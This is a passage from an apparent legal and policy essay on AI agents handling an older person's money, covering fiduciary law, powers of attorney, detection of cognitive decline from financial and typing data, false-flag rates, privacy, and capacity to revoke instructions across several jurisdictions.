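The same question is more acute for trusts, because a trustee owns property and must manage it for someone else's benefit. *AI and trusteeship* (Brown, 2025) describes three scholars who are open to giving AI a fiduciary role, which carries a legal duty of loyalty. Anselmo Reyes thinks an AI could be an acceptable trustee of a deliberately created trust, with human "protectors" to assist it, and expects it to be cheaper and more consistent than a person. Aleksei Gudkov would let people choose to form fiduciary relationships with an AI as a "quasi-person". Zhaoyi Li foresees artificial fiduciaries in company boardrooms but insists on keeping a human involved.

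Brown argues that an AI cannot be a trustee under English law because it has no legal personality and so cannot answer for a breach of trust. The Trustee Act 2000 lets trustees delegate some functions, but on the assumption that the delegate is a legal person. Trustees may therefore use AI for operational work such as keeping records, but they must make discretionary decisions themselves.

Brown also argues that AI lacks the necessary judgment. In one of his examples, a beneficiary was entitled to 46/80ths of the shares in a hotel company. Those shares would have given him control of the company, making them worth more than 46/80ths of the total value, so the court had them sold instead. Brown thinks current AI can't reason this way, but he reports no test of it, and current models can explain why a controlling stake is worth extra. His point about accountability is much stronger because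 it would hold even if the software made excellent decisions.

By contrast, Palkowski (2026), in *From Prudent Man to Prudent Machine*, thinks an AI system can probably qualify as an "agent" to whom trustees of American trusts may delegate investment. The Uniform Prudent Investor Act, a model law that most states have adopted, allows this delegation but does not define "agent". Trustees must choose the agent carefully, set the terms of the delegation and review the results. Palkowski's reason is that courts have concentrated on whether trustees took these steps.

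A trustee who has taken all three steps is not responsible for the agent's investment decisions, even if they cause a loss. That is fair when the agent is a person or firm, because the Act also imposes a duty of care on the agent. If the agent were software, the trustee would escape liability and nobody would be liable in their place. Palkowski also describes AI as a tool for which the trustee remains responsible, which fits the Act better.

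### When the principal instructs the AI agent directly

Suppose Ruth never signs a power of attorney, and nobody else has authority over her money. It is settled that the AI agent is not her legal representative, but the consequences of this after she loses capacity mostly have to be inferred.

A person with capacity is responsible for the purchases that software makes on her instructions. If she later loses capacity, a court might have to choose whether to assess her capacity on the day she gave an instruction or the day the software carried it out. Suppose she gave the instruction at 72, when she had capacity, and the software made a purchase when she was 80 and no longer had it. On the first approach, the purchase would stand. On the second, a court could let someone acting for her cancel it. The first approach suits an electricity bill that she expected to keep paying, while the second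 suits an investment that the software picked recently and she never considered.

Ruth might also have a claim against the company that provides the agent. AI Frontiers notes that American law has not settled whether AI is a product, a service or something else, which would affect what she had to prove. The terms of service may also cap damages or send disputes to private arbitration. Kolt proposes dividing liability according to who could have prevented the harm and who has the resources to put it right. Both tests favor holding the company liable, since it can redesign the software and add safeguards, but courts do not have to follow Kolt's proposal.

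Ruth can give new orders for any decision she still has the capacity to make. Her daughter cannot give them, even if she knows the password, because being next of kin does not give her authority over her mother's money. The company can suspend the service if its terms allow, but that does not entitle it to choose new investments for Ruth. If Ruth can no longer make a power of attorney, someone will have to ask a court to appoint a guardian.

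The Uniform Act does not cancel Ruth's old instructions, because it governs authority that she gives to a person. If a court applied the Restatement's rule for agents by analogy, the instructions would probably cease to be valid once the company had notice that her incapacity was permanent. But the company may have no reason to look into her condition, and the payments will continue until someone intervenes.

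Another argument is that Ruth has appointed the company itself. Under section 102, a power of attorney can be any record that grants authority to act in the principal's place, even if it never uses the term. The National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws explains that the record must still appear to be a power of attorney. Ruth's agreement is an electronic record, the company is a legal person, and under section 113 it could accept the appointment by starting to act. The power would then be durable by default, and the company would owe Ruth the duties in section 114(a), whatever its terms of service provided.

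The company would reply that it only supplied software, which Ruth operated herself. Robinhood's terms, which make customers responsible for their agents, support that reply. The argument would be more likely to succeed against a company that promised to manage her finances.

### When a human representative uses the AI agent

Suppose that Ruth signed a durable power of attorney for her daughter, who uses the AI agent to pay her mother's bills. The daughter's position is much clearer because she is the representative. She owes Ruth the duties in section 114, even when she hands the work to software.

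Under section 114(g), a representative who delegates her authority to "another person", or engages another person for the principal, is not liable for that person's mistakes as long as she took care in choosing and monitoring them. The daughter could rely on this protection if she hired an accountant, but on the plain words of the section it does not cover the AI agent's mistakes, because software is not a person.

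She might argue that she hired the company behind the software, and that the software's errors were the company's errors. This is plausible if the company provides a managed bill-paying service, but less so if it only licenses an app. Delegating her own authority would also be a problem, because the Act requires the power of attorney to expressly grant the right to delegate.

Without section 114(g), the daughter still owes her ordinary duty of care, but under section 114(f) she is not liable for a fall in the value of Ruth's property unless she has breached a duty. The lack of section 114(g) protection matters most when the software does something she had no authority to do. For example, it might misread an appeal and send $3,000 to a new charity when the power of attorney does not allow gifts. If the software is only her tool, she has made an unauthorized gift, even if she chose the software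 carefully. Ruth could protect the daughter from this liability in advance, because section 115 lets a principal excuse her representative from liability for anything short of dishonesty, an improper motive or reckless indifference.

The daughter should therefore supervise the software at least as closely as she would an accountant. The three steps for trustees are a reasonable guide. She could also use Brown's distinction and let the software pay regular bills while she decides whether Ruth can still afford her gift to charity. These suggestions are drawn by analogy from trust law, and the Uniform Act does not require them.

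The daughter can give the software new instructions within the limits of her authority, and so can Ruth while she has capacity. If a court appoints a guardian for Ruth's property, section 108 makes the daughter accountable to the guardian as well as to Ruth, but her authority continues unless the court limits or ends it. In states that have adopted the broader version of section 120, a business can be liable if it refuses a properly acknowledged power of attorney without a permitted reason. That rule probably does not require a bank to let the daughter's AI agent log in, because the power of attorney gives authority to her and not to her software.

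When Ruth loses capacity, her daughter's authority continues, and the daughter can keep, change or cancel the instructions Ruth gave at 72. Those instructions no longer bind the daughter as orders, but they are evidence of Ruth's expectations, which section 114(a) requires the daughter to follow.

The daughter's authority ends if she dies, resigns or becomes incapacitated, but the software will go on paying bills under the settings she left. Ruth can name a successor in the power of attorney, and that person will need to know that the software exists and how to get into it.

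## Detecting a decline in capacity

Under the Restatement, a human agent's authority can depend on what the agent has reason to know about the principal's condition. Ruth's AI agent has more chances to notice a decline than most relatives do. It handles every payment, reads every message she sends it and, if it runs on her phone, could record how fast she types and how often she corrects herself. Working out from this whether she can make a particular decision is much harder than noticing a decline.

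### Late payments and falling credit scores

Physicians have long advised families to "look for dementia in the checkbook", as Whittaker (2026) reports in *Could Your Bank Account Reveal Dementia Before Diagnosis?* Economists have tested this advice by linking Americans' credit reports to their records from Medicare, the federal health insurance program for older people.

*Financial Presentation of Alzheimer Disease and Related Dementias* (Nicholas, Langa and colleagues, 2021) examined the credit records of 81,364 people who lived alone, of whom 27,302 had a dementia diagnosis. After adjustment for age, health and other differences, people who later received a diagnosis were already more likely six years before it to have a credit account 30 or more days late (7.7%, against 7.3% of similar people without dementia). Two and a half years before diagnosis, they were also more likely to have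 a subprime credit score, which signals a high risk of default (8.5% against 8.1%). Just after diagnosis, the gap in missed payments had widened to one percentage point. The study found no similar rise before a diagnosis of arthritis, glaucoma or hip fracture, so general ill health probably does not explain the pattern.

Six years is a long lead time, but the gap at that point was only four people in a thousand. The study may understate the problem because credit reports leave out most rent and utility bills.

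*The financial consequences of undiagnosed memory disorders* (Gresenz, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) was a larger study and found stronger effects. It followed 2.4 million people, about 477,000 of whom were diagnosed with dementia. The researchers matched credit and medical records by Social Security number, whereas the earlier study had used details such as birth date and neighborhood, and they measured how each person's record changed over time. Six years before diagnosis, 7.6% of the people who would develop dementia had an overdue account. Dementia had raised that rate by 1.5 percentage points one year before diagnosis, and by 3.1 points in the six months after diagnosis. Credit scores were five to seven points lower in the year before diagnosis, on a scale from 280 to 850. The effects were at least twice as large for Black Americans as for White Americans, partly because Black Americans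 tend to be diagnosed later in the disease.

These results are convincing for groups but nearly useless for judging one person. On the study's figures, about 91 of every 1,000 people a year away from a diagnosis have an overdue account, and 76 of those 91 would have had one anyway. The other 909 are up to date. If Ruth had never paid late in fifty years, a first missed payment would deserve more attention than these averages suggest, though neither study measured how much more.

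Gresenz also leads a project to train machine-learning models on credit data to detect Alzheimer's early. It runs until January 2027, according to NIH RePORTER's *Using Digital Signals from Credit Data for Early Detection of Alzheimer's Disease*.

### Changes in spending and investing

An agent with access to a bank account can see far more than a credit bureau can. *Early Behavioral Markers of Loss of Financial Capacity* (Trendl, Anwyl-Irvine and colleagues, 2025) used the records of a large British bank to study 16,742 customers whose representatives had registered a power of attorney and told the bank that the customer had lost financial capacity. Such a report is closer to the legal question than a diagnosis of dementia, although it rests on the representative's word. The study compared these customers with 50,226 others of similar age, sex and income on 344 measures over the ten years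 before registration.

During the last five years, the share of customers who paid for hotels was about 10 percentage points lower among those who lost capacity than in the comparison group, and the share who bought clothes was 9 points lower. The share who received attendance allowance, a British benefit for people who need help with personal care, was 30 points higher. Those who lost capacity also logged in to online banking about one fewer time a month, lost more cards and asked for more new PINs.

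On average, higher spending on charity, insurance and household bills came first, about ten years before registration. Travel declined next, then hobbies, then spending on self-care. Financial errors such as lost cards appeared only two years before registration, but the bank did not have those records for the full ten years, so the errors may have started sooner.

Most of these signs would also fit someone who is physically frail but has no cognitive decline. Frailty alone may lead a person to stop traveling, heat the house all day and claim a care benefit, and the researchers did not match the groups on physical health. Extra giving may reflect a change in judgment, but it may also reflect a forgotten direct debit or more hours at home answering calls from fundraisers. The difference in giving was also small (about one percentage point for animal charities). If Ruth doubled her charity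 gift, her agent would learn very little about her capacity.

If Ruth starts overriding her agent's investments with unusual orders, that may deserve more attention than a late bill. *Dementia and Long-run Trajectories in Household Finances* (Li, McGarry and colleagues, 2026) compared 2,312 Americans who developed probable dementia, judged by their scores on cognitive tests, with 8,431 who did not. The first group's wealth began to fall behind about six years before the dementia appeared. The early losses were mostly in stocks, bonds and funds, which take some thought to manage. Lower earnings, medical bills and deliberate spending did not explain these losses, which left poor financial decisions as the most likely cause.

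Asking people whether they can manage their money would miss many problems. *Management of Financial Assets by Older Adults With and Without Dementia* (Li, Wang and Nicholas, 2022) estimates from a 2018 national survey that 7.4 million older Americans with dementia or a milder impairment were managing their household's money. Of those with dementia, 43% reported no difficulty. About a third of them owned shares, retirement accounts or home loans, which the researchers classed as risky. Spouses often don't take over, either. *Many with Dementia Manage Finances*, from the Center for Retirement Research, describes a study by the economists Joanne Hsu and Robert Willis in which 80% of married people who had been in charge of the finances kept the job after their cognition declined.

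### Typing, speech and conversation

A phone can record typing speed, the delay between keys and the number of errors without its owner having to do anything. Researchers have started to try this passive monitoring outside the clinic. *Passive Smartphone Sensing Reveals Gait and Typing Biomarkers of Cognitive Impairment* (Shen, Benge and colleagues, 2026) enrolled 21 people aged 65 or over in Austin, Texas, for a year. An app collected data from their phones continuously, and they took cognitive tests every six months. The setting was realistic, but a sample of 21 is too small to establish how often such a system would be wrong.

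*Passively collected smartphone behaviour as a reliable and feasible measure* (Keijzer, van Liere and colleagues, 2025) examines typing speed and precision in people with and without Alzheimer's disease. The evidence is somewhat better for multiple sclerosis, which can also affect thinking. *Digital remote monitoring of people with multiple sclerosis*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment in which 102 patients and 24 healthy people typed as usual on a special phone keyboard for 14 days. The patients' typing correlated only weakly to moderately with their results on standard cognitive tests. The review concludes that there is still little evidence on how to monitor cognition passively in a valid and reliable way.

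Typing can also change for reasons unrelated to dementia. *Keying Into Cognition*, a 2026 study, used everyday typing to estimate how quickly people with mood disorders processed information. If an agent detected that Ruth was typing more slowly, it could not easily tell whether the cause was early dementia, depression, arthritis or a new phone.

Speech and conversation give an agent more evidence of decline. *Digital Therapeutics for Cognitive Impairment*, a 2025 review, lists fluency, complexity and coherence of speech as possible markers for early screening. An agent that talks with Ruth every day could compare her language now with her language five years earlier, which a doctor meeting her for the first time cannot do. But a system that performs well on recordings of people who have agreed to take a test would still have to be tested on everyday messages, such as a hurried note about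 a gas bill that autocorrect or dictation may have altered.

The most accurate of these digital tools is BioCog, a short test that patients take by themselves. *Primary care detection of Alzheimer's disease using a self-administered digital cognitive test* (2025) reports that BioCog detected cognitive impairment with 85% accuracy in older people who had gone to a primary-care doctor with cognitive symptoms. It did better than the standard pencil-and-paper tests and the doctors' own evaluations. An AI agent could offer Ruth a similar test, but she would have to agree to take it, and the result would only indicate cognitive impairment in general.

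*Artificial Intelligence and Digital Biomarkers for Early Detection and Monitoring* (2026) warns that mild cognitive impairment has many possible causes, so a digital marker of it does not establish that someone has Alzheimer's disease. The review recommends using such markers to pick out people who need further tests.

### How clinicians assess financial capacity

A clinician assesses how a person reasons about money, as well as how much they remember. According to *Late-Onset Erotomanic Delusions, Cognitive Impairment, and Ventriculomegaly in an Older Adult*, a 2026 case report, a formal assessment covers four abilities:

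- understanding financial concepts
- appreciating one's own financial situation
- reasoning about financial decisions
- communicating a choice

These overlap with the four tasks in section 3 of the English Mental Capacity Act, but the Act does not list appreciation. Ruth might be able to explain clearly what a scam is and still be unable to see that the man on the phone is running one.

If a woman tells her agent to reinvest the rest of her income, someone assessing her capacity to make that decision might ask her what the agent bought last month, how much she could lose, and how she would pay her carer if shares fell. The agent could not learn her answers from her typing speed, and only some of them would come up in her ordinary messages to it.

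An accurate diagnosis may not settle whether a person has capacity. *Let Us Talk Money* (Ariesen, Tuomainen and colleagues, 2024) reviews a study from Hong Kong in which psychiatrists interviewed older people, without knowing who had a diagnosis, and applied the section 3 criteria to everyday financial decisions such as paying bills. They judged 98% of the healthy people competent, 95% of those with mild cognitive impairment, and 53% of the 90 people with mild Alzheimer's disease. A detector that identified mild Alzheimer's perfectly, but treated it as a loss of capacity to pay bills, would therefore have been wrong about more than half of these patients.

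*The WALLET Study* reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Its researchers reviewed older people's checking account statements, then interviewed the account holders about the findings. They could usually establish whether someone had lost money through mismanagement or exploitation, but their data did not support declaring that people with memory loss lack financial capacity. The interviews matter because an odd payment often has a good explanation that only the person who made it can give.

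Assessors can reach different conclusions about the same person, partly because they have no single standard instrument. *Bridging the Gap Between Cognitive Health and Financial Capacity in Older Adults* (King McLaughlin, Taeckens and colleagues, 2019) found 22 different instruments in 39 studies. A test of counting change measures a different skill from a test of judging an investment. Two assessors who use the same test must still judge how much understanding the decision requires. An AI company that trained a detector on past assessments would build these differences into it.

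Capacity is also difficult to assess after the fact. The 2026 case report describes a retired financial consultant who sold his home and transferred roughly $200,000 while he held delusional beliefs about a romance. Nobody assessed his capacity when he made the transactions, and his doctors could not determine it afterwards from the record. An AI agent might help in such cases by recording what it told the principal, what she asked and what she answered. A later assessor could use that record, but would still have to decide whether her answers showed that she understood.

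### How often a warning would be right

Most people who use an AI agent will have capacity for most of their decisions, so even a good detector will be unreliable. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 of 1,000 people who use agents lack capacity for some decision, such as choosing investments. A detector flags 80% of the people who lack capacity (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10% of those who have it (a specificity of 90%). It would flag 64 people correctly and 92 wrongly.

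| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lacks capacity | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Has capacity | 92 | 828 | 920 |
| Total | 156 | 844 | 1,000 |

Of the 156 flags, 64 (41%) are correct. A flag therefore raises the chance that a principal lacks capacity from 8% to 41%, but she is still more likely than not to have capacity. In an English court, a flag would not by itself displace the presumption of capacity.

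The share of correct flags also depends on the decision. Suppose only 10 of the 1,000 people lack the capacity to cancel a small monthly gift. The same detector would flag 8 of them and 99 people who do have that capacity, so about 7% of its flags would be right. If an agent used one flag for all of Ruth's decisions, that flag would be wrong most often for the simplest ones.

Real systems have the same problem. *Advancing dementia identification using machine learning and real-world sequential health data* describes a model from New Zealand that detects dementia with 73% sensitivity and 87.5% specificity. If 80 people in 1,000 had dementia, it would correctly flag about 59 of them and wrongly flag 115 others, so 34% of its flags would be correct. The model also used hospital diagnoses and referrals to residential care, which Ruth's agent would not normally have access to. By contrast, 87%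 of BioCog's positive results were correct, partly because its patients had already gone to a doctor with symptoms and many of them were impaired. If a company gave the test to every customer over 65, a much smaller share of the positive results would be correct.

A second check can make the agent's flags considerably more reliable. Suppose the agent rechecks the 156 people it has flagged, using a check whose errors are independent of the first check's. It would flag about 51 of the 64 who lack capacity and only 9 of the 92 who have it, so 85% of the people flagged twice would lack capacity. If the second check did not flag a principal, the chance that they lacked capacity would fall to about 13%. However, if the agent required two flags, it would miss 29 of the 80 people who lack capacity, compared with 16 for a single check.

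It is optimistic to assume that the two checks make mistakes independently, because whatever caused the first mistake often lasts. Someone who types slowly because of arthritis will still type slowly next week. If half of the 92 people had a lasting trait like this and the detector flagged them every time, the second check would wrongly flag about 51 people, and only half of the double flags would be right. A second check therefore helps most when it measures something different. If Ruth's messages have become confused, asking her to explain a purchase in her own words would add more information than another week of messages.

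Frequent checking produces more false flags. If the detector ran once a month and its mistakes were independent, 72% of people with capacity would be falsely flagged at least once within a year. An agent that acted on a single flag would eventually treat almost everyone as if their capacity were in doubt.

### Automatic payment and hidden decline

Missed payments are one of the earliest warning signs of declining capacity. An agent that pays every bill on time removes this sign from a person's credit record and from their relatives' view. This effect is an inference, and researchers do not seem to have tested it directly.

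There is some indirect evidence that automation can hide a decline in capacity. Gresenz and colleagues found that trouble with credit cards began about six years before diagnosis, while trouble with mortgages began only about three years before. They note that people are more likely to pay mortgages automatically, which may have hidden the early effects. But a mortgage payment is also a fixed sum that is easier to plan for, and people may fall behind on a card before they risk their home. In *The digitalisation of finance management skills in dementia since the COVID-19 pandemic*, an interview study, one carer could not say whether the person she cared for had had problems with money, because that person paid for shopping by card.

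A bank could test the idea with the kind of data Trendl and colleagues used. It would compare customers who paid most of their bills automatically with similar customers who paid by hand, and check whether the first group's representatives stepped in later or after larger losses. The comparison would have to account for organized people being more likely to set up automatic payments.

According to Whittaker, Nicholas nevertheless recommends automatic bill payment as a protection. Nicholas has good reason to, because late fees and a damaged credit score do harm, and people should not have to suffer them so that their relatives can spot a decline. But a family that relies on the agent to pay bills will have to look for other signs.

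Some of those signs would still appear after automation. *Dementia and patient safety in the community*, a study of family carers, describes a woman who found that her sister was paying for three television licenses and receiving books she did not know she had ordered. An agent told to pay Ruth's bills might pay for three licenses on time, but it could also detect that she needs only one. It could also detect that she approves every request within seconds or asks the same question four times in a morning. Her daughter would see none of this without access to the agent's records.

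### Privacy and consent

Ruth gave the agent her financial data so that it could pay her bills. Using that data to look for dementia is a different purpose. ICS's *Balancing Data Protection and Health Considerations* (2024) raises this objection about banks predicting dementia from their customers' transactions. The General Data Protection Regulation, the European Union's main privacy law, requires companies to collect personal data for specific and legitimate purposes, so a bank would have to justify the new purpose clearly.

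One reply is that the agent has to read every payment anyway, and banks already watch for unusual transactions to prevent fraud. This argument supports checking whether Ruth understood a particular payment, which is arguably part of handling her money properly. It gives less support for estimating whether she has a brain disease, because the estimate would be new, sensitive information that she never gave the company. Checking whether she understood a payment is also closer to the legal question of whether she can make that decision.

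Ruth could consent to monitoring when she sets up the agent at 72. Her consent would mean more if she chose which signs the agent may look for and who may be told about them than if she accepted a paragraph in the terms of service. The customers in the British bank study had agreed, when they opened their accounts, to the use of their anonymized data for research. That agreement would not have covered watching them individually and telling their children. Even specific consent may not last. At 78, Ruth might tell the agent to stop watching her when her capacity to make that decision is in doubt.

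People who fear losing control of their money may also hide their difficulties. *Should Alexa diagnose Alzheimer's?*, a 2022 paper on home monitoring devices, notes that patients hide difficulties from relatives and doctors, and counts this in favor of monitoring because a device might confirm a problem the patient denies. But the same fear could lead Ruth to stop using the agent or to make her riskier payments elsewhere. The paper also questions whether doctors who treat older people would have time to deal with the alerts.

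The best argument for monitoring is that noticing a decline early may save people money. Li, McGarry and colleagues found that the wealth gap stopped growing, and even began to close, among people who reported a diagnosis by the time their dementia appeared, but kept widening among those with a late diagnosis or none. The early diagnosis may not have caused the difference, because people who get one may have more attentive families. The finding also concerns doctors' diagnoses, and an automated flag that is wrong more often than right might not have the same benefit.

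A false flag could seriously harm Ruth if it reached an insurer or a relative who wanted control of her money. It would do much less harm if it only led the agent to explain the next payment more carefully. The objection is therefore stronger against sharing a flag than against producing one, although a company that stores flags could later leak them, sell them or be forced to give them to a court.

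A company that runs a payment agent may profit from knowing that a customer's judgment is failing, since impairment makes people easier to exploit. HIPAA, the main American medical privacy law, mostly covers health-care providers and insurers, so it would not usually stop the company from using an inference about dementia to decide what to sell the customer.

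## Changing or revoking instructions when capacity is in doubt

One evening Ruth, now 78, writes to her AI agent, "Stop the charity money." Ten minutes later she adds, "Give it to Dennis instead." She has repeated herself all day, and nobody has assessed her capacity. A revocation normally takes effect once the agent has notice of it, but Ruth may not have revoked anything if she does not understand what she is ending. How much she has to understand varies between legal systems.

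The most detailed American rules cover health care and were not written with software in mind. They are useful here because they specify what happens while a person's capacity to revoke an instruction is in doubt.

### Utah's objection procedure

The Uniform Law Commission's 1993 model law on health-care decisions left open what should happen when a patient disagrees with a finding that she lacks capacity. Its *Uniform Health-Care Decisions Act* (2023) addresses this. Utah adopted the 2023 act with some changes as the Utah Code's *Uniform Health Care Decisions Act*, which took effect on January 1, 2026.

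Suppose Ruth lives in Utah, has appointed her daughter to make health-care decisions for her when she cannot, and now wants to dismiss her. Section 103 presumes that Ruth has the capacity to do this. The test in section 102 is also undemanding. Ruth must be able to communicate her decision (with help if she needs it), recognize who her daughter is, and understand the general nature of their relationship, but she does not have to understand any treatment. The Uniform Law Commission gives the example of a patient who cannot follow a complex medical decision but knows that she has fallen out with her sister and no longer wants her in charge.

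Only a finding by a court or a qualified professional can overturn the presumption that Ruth has capacity. The professional is normally a physician, a psychologist, or a physician assistant or advanced practice nurse with the right training. They must examine Ruth in her current condition, reach a reasonable degree of certainty, and sign a record that gives the cause, extent and probable duration of her incapacity. Her relatives cannot make the finding, even the daughter who is her representative. If the cause was an infection, the finding lapses when the infection clears. A diagnosis alone is not a finding. Under these rules, a pattern detected in Ruth's messages could not count as a finding either, however accurate the detector, because detecting it does not involve examining her.

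Section 104 then gives Ruth a right to object. Someone must tell her about the finding as soon as reasonably feasible. She can object by telling or writing to the professional in charge of her care, or by any other act that makes her objection clear. She doesn't have to give reasons, and the section doesn't require her to pass a capacity test to object.

Her objection has an immediate effect. Everyone must again treat her as having capacity, and under section 117 her daughter's power to decide for her ceases. That changes only if:

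- Ruth withdraws the objection
- a court finds that she lacks capacity
- she needs a prompt treatment decision to avoid imminent death or serious harm
- a second qualified professional, who is not a relative of the first, confirms the finding

Even a second finding is not enough to withdraw life-sustaining treatment that Ruth is asking for. Only a court can settle that.

Section 114 applies the same scheme to revocation. Ruth can dismiss her daughter by any act that clearly shows she means to, including a remark to a nurse. Once her daughter knows, she must tell the professional in charge. Others can refuse to recognize the dismissal only if a court or a professional has found that Ruth lacks the capacity to revoke. If Ruth objects to a professional's finding, a second professional must confirm it. A finding that she cannot choose between two treatments is not enough, because it concerns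 a different decision.

If nobody has made a finding of incapacity, Ruth's "stop" is valid. The people who doubt her capacity have to act, and quickly if they want to prevent the consequences. If they go to court, a Utah judge must appoint a lawyer for Ruth if she has none, and can find incapacity only on clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than the balance of probabilities. The model law offered states an optional timetable of seven days to hold a hearing and seven more to decide, but Utah kept only the words "as soon as possible".

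The procedure gives Ruth a second opinion only if she objects. This is a weakness in dementia, because a person who goes along with whatever a doctor tells her can lose the right to revoke based on one professional's opinion.

In its comments, the Commission treats amending an instruction differently from revoking it. It considers an amendment at least partly a new decision, which the person must have the capacity to make. By that reasoning, Ruth's two messages are a revocation and a new gift, and the revocation could be valid even if the gift is not.

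Utah's law goes furthest for people who never appointed anyone. A relative can usually become their "default surrogate", but under section 113 Ruth can veto a particular relative by clearly communicating that she does not want that person, even if she lacks the capacity to make an advance directive. The Commission's reason is that patients without capacity may still have a strong sense that they are uncomfortable with someone. The veto is also fairly safe, since another eligible person can often take over.

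### Wisconsin and New York

Under the Wisconsin Statutes' *Revocation of power of attorney for health care* (2023), a principal may revoke the power "at any time", for example by tearing up the document or signing a dated statement. The Wisconsin Board on Aging and Long Term Care, a state agency, points out in its *Position Paper on Revocation and Execution of Power of Attorney* that the statute requires no particular state of mind. It concludes that a principal can revoke even after two clinicians have certified her incapacity. But to make a new power, she must be of "sound mind", which two disinterested witnesses judge when she signs.

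The Board sees one limit on the principal's right to revoke the power. If a court has declared her incompetent, the power remains in force unless the court revokes it, which implies that she no longer can. All of this is an agency's interpretation, not a court ruling, and someone could argue that "at any time" only means that the right has no deadline.

Tennessee allows people to revoke a living will, which records their wishes about treatment near death, "without regard to the declarant's mental state or competency", according to the statute reproduced in PocketLaw's *Revocation of Declaration*. Tennessee's rule is a poor model for a message that cancels a payment, because a living will usually refuses treatment, and revoking one by mistake usually means that doctors keep the patient alive. *The living will system in mainland China* instead proposes that only a patient with full capacity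 should be able to revoke a living will. It cites the protection of life as one reason, but its rule could hold a confused patient who now asks for treatment to an earlier refusal.

New York uses one definition of capacity for both granting and revoking a financial power of attorney. The New York General Obligations Law's *Application and definitions* (2021) defines it as the "ability to comprehend the nature and consequences" of the act. The New York Law Revision Commission's *Law Revision Commission Commentary*, which discusses an earlier draft, traces this wording to the test for making a contract. Granting a power can still be harder than revoking it, because a person would have to foresee more to give someone power to sell her house than to take that power away.

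If Ruth fails the test, she depends on other people to remove her agent. According to New York's power of attorney form, which Counsel Stack reproduces, a principal can revoke for any reason while she is of sound mind, and after that a court can remove an agent "for acting improperly". That would not help Ruth if her daughter were honest but overbearing. Revoking a health-care proxy is easier. USLegal's *How do you revoke a living will?* quotes a New York statute that presumes every adult competent to revoke one unless a court has ordered otherwise. The same statement from Ruth could therefore end her daughter's authority over surgery but not over the gas bill.

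### The English test

In England and Wales, a person must have capacity to revoke a lasting power of attorney. The main case is *SAD v SED* (2017), which the barristers' chambers Kings Chambers describes as the first on this question since the Mental Capacity Act. A woman with bipolar disorder had appointed her mother and two daughters in 2014 to protect her property during her hypomanic phases. In September 2015 she signed a deed to revoke the power, prepared by a solicitor she had not used before. Her daughters challenged the deed.

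The judge held that a person revoking a power of attorney needs to know whom she appointed and what they can do on her behalf. She must also understand why ending the arrangement is needed or useful, and what would probably follow from ending it. The judge warned against setting the test too high, but also thought it right to consider whether she could weigh her original reasons for choosing them. A psychiatrist reported that the woman could understand and retain this information but could not weigh it. The court preferred that report to the solicitor's assessment and found that she lacked the capacity to revoke.

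The court then ended the power of attorney anyway and appointed a professional deputy. Kings Chambers attributes this to her very strong wishes and feelings. The summary in Law Journals gives more weight to the judge's view that the family's relationships could not recover while the daughters controlled the money. On either account, her attempt to stop the arrangement strongly influenced the outcome even though it had no legal effect.

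Making a lasting power of attorney requires more understanding than revoking one. Kingsley Napley's *Challenging the registration of a Lasting Power of Attorney* (2022) lists what the donor must understand under a 2022 case, including the power's effect, which assets it covers, when the attorneys can use it, the donor's right to revoke it, and its advantages and disadvantages. The law firm concludes that someone may be able to revoke a power but not make a new one, and may then need a deputy. If Ruth lived in England, she might succeed in dismissing her daughter as attorney but then have a stranger managing her money.

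The English test for revoking is still harder to meet than Utah's. Ruth must give a reason, and she may also have to consider why she chose her daughter. A woman with dementia could know that she no longer trusts her daughter but have forgotten why she chose her six years ago.

A court can delay deciding whether to honor a doubtful revocation. In *Re YW* (2016), the only evidence about a woman's capacity to revoke was inconclusive. According to New Law Journal's *Mental health* (2016), the Court of Protection ordered a specialist assessment and suspended her attorneys' authority until the assessment arrived. An objection under Utah law has a similar effect without a judge.

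### Two disputed powers of attorney

*Pirie v Pirie*, an Alberta case, shows that someone with a serious diagnosis can still have the capacity to change representatives. According to Watson Hamilton's *Capacity to Make and Revoke an Enduring Power of Attorney* (2017), a man signed a springing power of attorney in 2008 that named his wife and three children. In May 2016, when he was about 88, a doctor and the four relatives declared him incapable, which brought the power into effect. That July, he revoked it and appointed his brother, with immediate effect. By the time of the hearing, the four relatives owed him at least $7 million.

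A psychologist had diagnosed moderate dementia, while a neurologist found only mild cognitive impairment. But even the psychologist thought the man understood what a power of attorney was. Alberta's courts use a test from a 1988 English case, under which he had to understand four things: his attorney could take complete control of his affairs, could do anything with his property that he could do, would keep that authority if he lost capacity, and could not then be dismissed without a court's approval. He passed the test, which the judge considered appropriate even for someone who could not look after his own finances.

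The family argued that the court should also consider whether his reasons were rational, and two of his own three medical experts favored doing so. Justice Hall refused, calling this a "slippery slope", but examined the reasons anyway and found them ample. The man felt his children treated him like a child, did not want his debtors in control of his money, and trusted his brother.

Watson Hamilton objects that the decision made a clear test unclear, since nobody can now be sure whether reasons count. A judge can reconcile the two halves of the decision by using someone's reasons as evidence of what he understands, without requiring them to be wise. A man who says "they owe me money" has shown that he knows who his attorneys are and why their control matters. If Ruth's agent asks why she wants to stop the gift, it should check her answer for that sort of understanding, and "I'm tired of their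 letters" would be enough.

*Matter of Viris W.* had the opposite outcome. On August 7, 2019, Viris W. signed a power of attorney that let her son handle real estate for her. Thirteen days later he transferred her property in Brooklyn to one of her grandsons, who mortgaged it. In 2021 a court found her incapacitated and appointed a guardian, who asked it to declare that she had already been incapacitated when she signed. Her neurologist testified that he had diagnosed dementia and brain atrophy in 2017 and that her condition was unlikely to have improved by 2019. The trial court agreed and revoked the power of attorney, and the grandson appealed.

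In February 2026, the Appellate Division, Second Department, upheld the order in *Matter of Viris W. (Rosalind W.)*. New York presumes that people are competent, even those with a condition that affects their thinking. But medical evidence of a mental illness or defect shifts the burden to whoever relies on the document, who must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the signer had capacity when signing it. The grandson had not done so. The court ruled on the power of attorney and did not decide what would happen to the deed or the mortgage.

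The cases differ partly in their evidence. In *Pirie*, experts had asked the man about powers of attorney around the time he signed one. In *Viris W.*, the appeal court mentions no evidence of what the woman understood on the day, so a diagnosis from two years earlier was enough.

*Viris W.* did not involve anyone trying to revoke a power they had signed while well. If a New York court applied the same burden to a revocation, Ruth, or whoever relied on her revocation, might have to prove that she had understood it, because of her diagnosis. In a Utah court, anyone who wanted to stop her from dismissing her health-care agent would have to prove, to the same high standard, that she had not understood what she was doing.

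### Should stopping need less capacity than starting?

Wisconsin and, to a lesser degree, Utah and England make it easier to end a power than to create one. The argument for extending this to an AI agent rests on several premises:

- Different decisions can require different amounts of understanding.
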